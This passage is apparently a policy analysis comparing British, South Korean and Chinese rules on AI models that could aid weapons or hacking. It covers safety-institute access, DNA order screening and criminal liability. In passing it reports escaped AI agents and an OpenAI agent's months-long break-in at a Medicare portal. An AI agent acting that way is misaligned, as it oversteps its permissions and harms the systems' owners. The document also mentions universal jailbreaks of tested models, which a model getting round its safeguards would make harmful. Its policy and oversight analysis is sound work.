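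MSIT won't fine anyone during the grace period, which lasts until at least 22 January 2027. It also said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. That leniency is reasonable for a labelling rule, but when a model can help make a virus, waiting for deaths before investigating defeats the purpose of assessing risk in advance.

The Act requires foreign companies above certain sizes to appoint a domestic representative, and one of the tests is a million average daily users in Korea. Without a representative, officials in Seoul might have to serve an order on an office in California. The representative submits the results of the company's safety work under Article 32, and the law treats the representative's breaches as the company's own.

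Even if a company has a representative in South Korea, the Korean AI Safety Institute needs the company's consent to test its model, because the ministry can investigate only when it suspects a breach, and a model can be dangerous before its developer has broken any rule. Open-weight developers may not need a representative, because people who run a downloaded model on their own machines aren't included in counts of daily users.

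### The British gaps that matter for weapons and hacking

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change that. It can't order a company to fix a fault or delay a release either.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British AI safety law. The committee has eleven members from three parties, and its chair, Liam Byrne, belongs to the governing Labour Party. The report calls AISI's work "invaluable" but stresses that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when official and company assessments differ.

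Four of the gaps bear directly on weapons and hacking.

**Risk thresholds.** Britain has no official definition of how much danger is acceptable, so each company decides for itself. For example, no British rule determines whether safeguards against biological misuse are good enough if an AISI expert can break them in seven hours.

AISI has to use a model to measure what it can do. Once a closed model is on sale, AISI can buy access like any other customer, but the safeguards then hide much of what the model could do for someone who got past them.

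The third gap is the power to block a model's launch. If AISI found that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, no AI law would let AISI stop the developer from launching it anyway. The government could warn the public and call the company. That would probably work in most cases, because few companies want to be known for ignoring such a warning, but it would be reckless to depend on it every time.

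The fourth is irreversible release, which mainly means publishing a model's weights. The committee is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose increasingly capable open-weight models are cheap and easy to adopt.

Parliament would get little from closing only one of these gaps. A power to stop would be arbitrary without a threshold for using it, and a threshold would be hard to enforce on a model AISI had never seen. The committee recognises this, and wants the government to explain how several kinds of law would work together, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wants compulsory incident reporting and independent checks on companies' safety claims, which would help officials find cases where they need to act.

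By convention the government replies to such reports within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027.

### From a promised bill to a Manchester Compact

Ministers once agreed that a law was needed. In January 2025 the government told another Commons committee that it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

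The emphasis had changed six months later, when an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. The minister, Clark, replied that expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In May 2026 an MP told another minister that voluntary commitments through AISI were insufficient. The minister pointed first to existing rules at the point of use, and then to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 (Westminster Brief).

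This is the logic of a use-based category, and it is a weak answer to a question about weapons.

On 4 September 2026, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law doesn't target those who create AI systems, and called for dedicated legislation. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, but its complaint applies at least as well to weapons. On 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

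On 30 November, Burnham decided to seek international agreement on principles before pursuing a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The "Manchester Compact" he hopes to conclude through the G20 would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

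Starting abroad makes some sense. The United States, China and South Korea all belong to the G20, so Burnham would be negotiating with the governments that have jurisdiction over most frontier developers. A British bill passed in 2027 would affect Moonshot far less than a rule Beijing had agreed to enforce.

G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and every member has to accept the wording. The compact's leading principle is also poorly suited to preventing misuse. Burnham wants humans to stay in control of AI, but a model that helps a poisoner is under human control. Disclosure and independent checks would be much more useful against weapons and hacking, especially if the text required governments to test models for the ability to help with either before release.

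Britain could also pass a bill now that gives AISI a right of access, and still negotiate the compact. It would arguably have more influence in the G20 if it could show other governments a law that worked. The best reason to wait is that companies or Washington might respond to a British law by withholding models, but models have already been withheld without one.

### The White House and the seventeen days

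Supporters of the British approach say that companies cooperate more fully when access is voluntary than when the law demands it. In a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, the government argues that working with the companies lets it run scientific tests of new capabilities, and promises to test both open and closed models, wherever they come from. Critics reply that cooperation will fail exactly when a company and the government disagree.

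| When | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | AISI had access before release |
| Early September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic released it to American organisations without giving it to AISI |
| Early September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | AISI tested it in the week OpenAI released it |
| 24 September to 11 October | New OpenAI and Anthropic models | The White House asked the companies to keep them from AISI until a US review, then reversed its request |
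| By 1 December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI tested them with safeguards against hacking switched off |

The last case is good evidence for the supporters. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but its engineers would still have to switch off the right safeguards, explain odd results and answer testers' questions. OpenAI gave AISI a version that let it test the models' actual capabilities.

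Even so, legal powers don't always ruin a working relationship. Bank supervisors can demand records and impose penalties, yet they still have frank conversations with the banks. South Korea's experience can't show whether legal powers would harm cooperation, because its institute has no right of access either. But the institute's trouble getting models shows that safety duties alone don't bring cooperation.

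The refusal over Mythos 5.1 is the most important because the missing test concerned both weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also reported that the model had the strongest overall hacking ability of any it had released.

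Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and sold the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards on biology and hacking. Anyone with an account could try Fable 5.1, but AISI would have needed Mythos 5.1, or something like it, to measure what a person could do after getting past those safeguards. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never before released a model without submitting it to AISI.

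The September refusals seem to have resulted from a White House request, rather than from a quarrel between a company and the institute, as critics had expected. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until US agencies had tested them. A senior official explained that the companies were American and that the White House had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. The stated purpose was to secure American systems before sharing a model with partners.

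AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account. American agencies may have already finished with it, or the policy may have been less uniform than the official suggested. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1 as quickly as possible, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to avoid British testers.

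The White House then reversed itself, and American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a report in the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restoration of access. Diplomacy deserves some credit, since Britain got the decision changed without a statute, but 17 days is a long time because a company can launch a model in an afternoon.

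No company is publicly known to have refused AISI's advice to hold back a model, so these cases don't test the critics' argument directly. The closest evidence is that companies kept releasing models even though AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Some of those decisions were probably right, but the companies made them without giving the public a say.

Supporters of soft rules also argue that standards move faster than statutes, but this is true only if the standards are added to the tests that companies have to pass. TC260 writes standards quickly, yet two years after it named biological weapons in its Framework, the compulsory assessment of Chinese chatbots still concentrates on content.

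### Most frontier developers answer to someone else

According to the committee's own evidence, firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. This limits what the committee's proposals could achieve. South Korea is in much the same position because, although its own companies build large models, the strongest ones on its market are foreign.

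| | China | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials demand information from developers? | Yes, for public services, including about training data | Yes, if they find or suspect a breach | No general power for frontier AI |
| Can they require a test before release? | Yes, for public chatbots, mostly on content | They can require a risk assessment by the company, for some very large models | No |
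| Can they stop a model? | They can suspend a public service | They can order a company to end a breach | No specific power |
| Frontier developers at home | DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and others | Companies that mostly trail the American leaders | Google DeepMind, which an American company owns |

Britain has more influence than the committee's sentence suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic also employ people there. British officials could inspect an office in the city, but the models and the computers that run them may be elsewhere, and all three companies have strong reasons to obey the US government first.

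A country can also regulate foreign companies through its market, as South Korea does. OpenAI has to follow local rules to serve Korean or British customers. This works best for closed models with many paying users and badly for open-weight models, because a developer in China can publish one without having any customers in the UK.

Market rules would also have missed Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. For example, a 2025 law requiring AISI to test every frontier model before it went on sale in Britain wouldn't have applied to it. Such a law could have covered Fable 5.1 and required that AISI get access to it without its safeguards. That would have given AISI much the same information, but the drafters would have needed to think of it in advance.

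The law might have helped more when the White House made its request. Politico described the government as asking, and a company can answer a request by saying that British law requires it to share the model. Washington would then have had to back down or issue a formal ban. It was capable of issuing one, since Jones reports that the Trump administration had banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos that summer, over fears that people could bypass its safeguards. A company facing both a British duty to share and an American ban would almost certainly obey the ban and withdraw from the British market.

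A British statute would therefore protect AISI's access from a reluctant company, and perhaps from an informal request, but probably not from a determined American government. That protection would still be useful, because companies can become reluctant for ordinary commercial reasons.

The United States uses both pressure and agreement. By July 2026 the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In June, though, it was reportedly still urging Meta to share its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). In October its AI task force said developers must report security incidents. In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the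 end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Those auditors could matter more to Britain and South Korea than many domestic rules, because they will work inside companies that neither country can easily reach. If their contracts include testing whether AI can help build weapons or mount cyberattacks, and let them share the results with allied institutes, both governments would gain evidence without having to compel anyone. But the companies agreed to this voluntarily and can presumably stop.

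China is in the strongest position of the three because its developers are based in the country. It can summon Zhipu's managers, inspect the company's records and suspend its chatbot. Britain and South Korea cannot do as much to OpenAI, an American company.

### Records of access that would settle the dispute

AISI could begin by publishing a log that lists, for every frontier model, the date AISI asked for access, the date it got access, whether the developer switched off the safeguards, and whether AISI could fine-tune the model. Where a company refused, the log would include the reason. In May 2024 the Commons science committee wanted the next government to name developers that didn't submit models for testing, Wired-Gov reported. The log would name them at almost no cost, and would show whether refusals were becoming more common.

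It should also record what happened after each test. If companies nearly always fix the serious problems AISI finds, or delay a model until they can, the case for voluntary access is strong. The critics would be proved right if companies launched several models over AISI's objections. AISI could leave dangerous details out of the public version and give them to Parliament's security committee.

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and fine companies that refuse, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026. After a year or two, researchers could compare the access that the Commission and AISI got to the same models. If the Commission's was quicker or deeper, Britain would have little reason to keep relying on companies' goodwill. But ministers would be right to hesitate to make access compulsory if companies gave the Commission late,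 heavily restricted versions and raised legal objections, while still giving AISI models with their safeguards off.

South Korea will provide a smaller test once its grace period ends. MSIT could ask the representative of a large American developer for the company's Article 32 results and check whether they include anything about pathogens or exploits. If they don't, MSIT could order the company to add this information and see whether a $20,000 fine is enough to make it comply.

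## Controls on materials, software and crime as an alternative

British and Korean officials have little power over an AI developer in California or Beijing, but they can inspect a DNA company in Oxford or a hospital in Busan. This is one reason to focus less on the model and more on controlling the later steps towards harm. Those steps are ordering synthetic DNA, buying a chemical precursor (an ingredient for a weapon), breaking into an unpatched computer and committing the crime itself.

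### Why guard the later steps

The main advantage of these controls is that they should work whatever model the attacker used. A DNA company that refuses a suspicious order stops the customer whether they learned what to buy from a closed chatbot, an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, or a book. The controls also don't depend on counting FLOP or on a developer granting access to its model.

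Much of the law also exists already. Under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, anyone in Britain who develops or acquires a biological weapon can go to prison for life. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 sets the same maximum sentence. A laboratory must tell the Home Office before it keeps or uses certain pathogens and toxins, or some of their genetic material. DSIT, the science ministry at the time, set out these laws in its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), which also advises companies that sell DNA.

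IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" on the path to a biological attack, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on synthetic genetic material. Cost no longer keeps amateurs out. Making the poliovirus genome from scratch cost $300,000 in 2002, but the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

Screening gene synthesis orders is cheap by comparison. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that puts the security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Some AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US Congress to make screening mandatory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. They have an obvious interest in putting the burden on another industry, but some of the gene synthesis companies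 that would bear it also signed.

### How a company checks a DNA order

A customer sends the company a sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Under the British guidance, the company should do three things first.

1. **Check the customer.** The company takes a name, an address and a statement of purpose, plus at least one further piece of evidence, such as the name of the institution's biosafety officer or a list of publications.
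2. **Check the sequence.** Software compares each stretch of 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with known organisms and finds the closest match. If that is a regulated pathogen or toxin, and no harmless organism shares the sequence, the order contains a "sequence of concern".
3. **Follow up.** The company asks why the customer needs the sequence. For the most dangerous pathogens it also asks for proof that the customer has notified the Home Office. If it still has doubts, it should tell the police.

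A university virologist would pass these checks with some paperwork, but someone who orders part of a dangerous virus to a home address and can't name an employer would fail them if the company follows the guidance.

In February 2026, a minister confirmed in answer to a parliamentary question that the UK's guidance for synthetic DNA companies was voluntary and that the government was still monitoring how many companies used it (Vallance, *Genetics*, 2026). An undated UK government policy paper had described only "a small increase in biosecurity risk" from wider access to synthetic DNA. By August 2026 ministers were more worried. They were considering amending existing law to make companies verify their customers and report alarming orders, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

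Without a domestic screening law, the main legal risk to a careless seller of genetic material comes from export controls. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that in most countries the authorities can penalise a company only for shipping dangerous genetic material abroad without a licence. Export controls don't cover a British company's sale to a buyer in Britain who intends harm, so a screening law would fill that gap.

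### Thirty-six of thirty-eight companies

The evidence suggests that screening works poorly today. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 companies, 36 sent enough material to reconstruct the genome. These included 12 of the 13 tested companies that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders.

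That test is strong evidence against relying on checks of DNA orders alone. Most of the suppliers were not rogue, and the buyer's story was weak. Splitting an order into pieces is a known problem, and DSIT encourages companies to look at everything a customer has ordered. But in 2024 it was still asking researchers for ways to detect an order spread across several companies.

Zakaria and colleagues add that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Screening probably covers a much larger share of orders, because the big companies commonly do it. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so a British statute would achieve less alone than alongside similar rules elsewhere.

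Elsewhere, the White House released a national screening policy on 5 November 2026, and the European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They think rules for access to that market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would also have to comply.

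AI also weakens the claim that screening works regardless of which model an attacker uses. AI design tools can produce proteins that work like a known toxin but are harder for screening software to recognise. Suppliers have updated their screening, with uneven results. Joshua, Janika and Tessa, writing for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has long championed screening, warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that AI agents may have made many current protocols inadequate without further patches. They add that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough, because genomes can now be assembled from short pieces in new ways. They remain optimistic about fixing this, but say they might eventually have to put other measures first.

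The quality of the model still matters, because a better one may help the customer get past the check. It could also help someone who never places an order, such as a laboratory worker who steals a live sample.

Joshua and colleagues are now looking at other physical checkpoints, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory, are another weak spot. DSIT asks manufacturers to build screening into these machines, but Joshua and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing them.

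Physical controls are better suited to chemical weapons than to biological ones. All three countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires governments to declare what their industries do with certain dual-use chemicals and to admit international inspectors. Chemicals don't reproduce as pathogens do, so an attacker who wants to hurt many people generally has to buy a lot of them, and a large order from an unfamiliar customer is easier to notice than an order for a tube of DNA.

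Governments should make DNA screening compulsory anyway. It costs little, and even an imperfect check will stop some people and leave records of others. But after the influenza test, it would be reckless to treat screening as a reason to let chatbots teach virology to anyone who asks.

### Laboratories in China and South Korea

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, bans biological weapons and bans helping anyone else to get them. It also requires organisations that buy equipment or biological agents on an official list to register them so that the authorities can trace them, and it bars private individuals from buying or owning them. As written, this is stricter than Britain's approach to individuals who might make poisons at home, though much depends on what the list contains.

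The law doesn't amount to a national rule on DNA orders. Mehta and Hopkins describe China as the largest market without one. China's biggest suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke, have joined the international consortium and attest that they screen orders. This is encouraging, but 12 companies that sent the influenza fragments had also done so.

South Korea's law on chemical and biological weapons bans making, holding and using them, and regulates the production and trade of dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Researchers who develop new microorganisms must also get approval from the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency. *Governing Synthetic Biology* criticizes this requirement for slowing down automated laboratories, which run through many designs quickly. The criticism is fair, and the requirement does little directly to stop someone who never applies. It could still be useful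 if DNA companies had to ask customers for proof of approval before filling risky orders.

South Korea's Synthetic Biology Promotion Act came into force in April 2026. *Co-evolutionary pathways of synthetic biology regulation* calls it the world's first standalone law on synthetic biology. As its title suggests, the Act's main purpose is to promote the field. Mehta and Hopkins don't include South Korea in their list of places with a screening policy in force or under consideration.

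### Hackers don't need a supplier

A cyberattack requires a computer and an internet connection, which nearly everyone has, so no supplier can prevent one by refusing an order. Defenders therefore have to find and repair flaws before attackers use them.

The British government has done fairly well at finding and fixing vulnerabilities in its own systems. Two pilots using frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reports that a central monitoring service has also helped cut the time government bodies take to fix known vulnerabilities from 50 days to eight.

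Faster repair helps only if discoveries don't rise faster still. The number of known flaws open at any time is roughly the number found each day multiplied by the days each takes to fix:

open flaws ≈ flaws found per day × days to fix

Suppose an organisation learns of 20 software flaws a day. If it takes 50 days to fix each one, it has about 1,000 open at once. Cutting that to eight days reduces the backlog to 160. If AI then raises discoveries to 125 a day, the backlog returns to 1,000. A roughly sixfold increase in discoveries, which AI could plausibly produce, would cancel the whole improvement.

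The pilots' total should therefore appear alongside the number of flaws found but not yet fixed. So should the vulnerability count for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers discoveries rather than repairs. Ministers can tell their own staff to install a patch, but they can't make a volunteer who maintains a free software library at weekends deal with dozens of reports by a deadline, even though thousands of companies may depend on that library.

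The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament in October 2026, would require organisations that provide critical services such as health, energy and transport to identify and manage cyber threats, including those from AI. The government is considering adding provisions on loss of control and on how organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Carla Baker of the security firm Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that much will depend on who is covered and what counts as an incident. A short reporting deadline won't help much if a break-in goes unnoticed, and Baker pointed out that the one by OpenAI's agent at Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose.

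The incidents of summer 2026 weaken the case for relying on victims' defences. Narayan (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence update*, the written statement HCWS314 of 7 September, that every organisation affected by the escaped agents had met the cyber security standards in its jurisdiction. Narayan thought that existing good practice for containing and monitoring agents would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. Whoever runs the agent has to apply that practice, so prevention still depends on the developer and its test environment.

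China takes a more centralised approach to repairing software flaws. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its network product has had to report it to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may not publish the details before a fix is available, except by arrangement with the authorities. They also may not share an undisclosed flaw with foreigners other than the product's maker. The deadline should speed up repairs, and the secrecy keeps criminals from reading about a flaw before it is fixed. The rules also give the Chinese state early knowledge of weaknesses in software that other countries use, which is a concern for those countries.

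South Korea's law on information and communications networks bans intrusion and the spread of malicious programs. It also requires online service providers to make a first report of a break-in within 24 hours of learning about it. Like the British Bill, it places the reporting duty on the organisation under attack.

### What Britain is buying

| Statement | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2026 | £115 million | Two programmes, on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents with AI agents |
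| 7 September 2026 | £210 million | Cyber security of public services |
| 7 September 2026 | £90 million over three years | Cyber resilience in the wider economy |
| 24 October 2026 | £165 million | AI biosecurity, including £100 million for a new laboratory |
| 24 October 2026 | £70 million | A centre that uses AI to find vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the economy |
| 24 October 2026 | £60 million | A "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defence |

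The October figures come from *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), in which HM Treasury also promises AISI another £120 million. The government hasn't said whether the £165 million includes any of September's £115 million, so adding the two could count some money twice.

The new AI Biosecurity Lab will start with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in support, largely as credits for their own models, which presumably cost them less than the stated value. The work is worthwhile and would also help against a natural epidemic, but it mostly deals with a pathogen that is already spreading. None of the biological projects listed in October is for checking DNA orders, the step at which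 the government could still prevent an attack.

Cyber spending targets the weak point more directly, but £70 million spent on finding flaws will do limited good unless someone also pays to fix them.

### Whether the law reaches the developer

If a chatbot helps a man to make a toxin, prosecutors can charge the man. Several existing laws also cover people who help.

| Country | Law | Who can be liable besides the attacker |
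|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Someone who supplies a program intending it for hacking, or believing that such use is likely |
| United Kingdom | Terrorism Act 2000 | Someone who gives instruction in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, unless their purpose had nothing to do with terrorism |
| China | Criminal Law, Article 285 | Someone who supplies tools made specially for intrusion, or who knows that the customer will use them for it |
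| China | Biosecurity Law | Someone who helps another person to obtain a biological weapon |
| South Korea | Network law, Article 48 | Someone who spreads malicious programs without good reason |
| South Korea | Chemical and biological weapons statute | Someone who supports the making or use of such weapons |

These laws suit the case of a criminal who strips the safeguards from an open model and sells it to hackers, but they are hard to apply to an ordinary developer. OpenAI or Zhipu would answer that it built a general-purpose tool, didn't know the customer who misused it and had instructed the model to refuse such requests. The British exception for people with no terrorist purpose would probably protect a chatbot company even if its model had given a full set of instructions.

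Criminal law is even harder to apply when an AI agent decides by itself to break into a computer. The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires a person who knows that the access is unauthorised. If the user asked for something harmless and the developer wasn't involved, there may be nobody to convict, because the agent isn't a person.

Biology has a similar gap. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) finds that responsibility is spread among the makers of design tools, DNA suppliers, research institutions and users, often in different countries. Placing a duty on DNA suppliers clarifies their responsibility but not that of the toolmakers.

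Testing could make it harder for a developer to plausibly claim ignorance. If AISI told a company that its model could guide a novice through making a virus, and the company released it unchanged, a prosecutor would have a stronger case than without the warning. The case would still be hard, because the company might know only that some customer could do harm, not that a particular customer would.

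Of these controls, export law comes closest to covering developers who intend no harm. Version 1.0 of TC260's Framework tells companies to follow export rules when they supply models abroad. China's Export Control Law requires a licence even for goods, technology and services that are not on any control list, if the exporter knows or should know that they may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. "Should know" is a much easier standard to meet than intent, and a worrying result when a model is tested on biology might be enough. Britain and South Korea also have rules on exports that could be used in such weapons, but British controls generally exempt technology in the public domain, which could include published model weights.

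Beijing doesn't seem to have used the clause against a language model, and doing so would upset the Chinese companies whose open models have won users around the world. The clause also applies only to exports, so a developer that needed a licence to offer a model in London could offer the same model in Shanghai without one.
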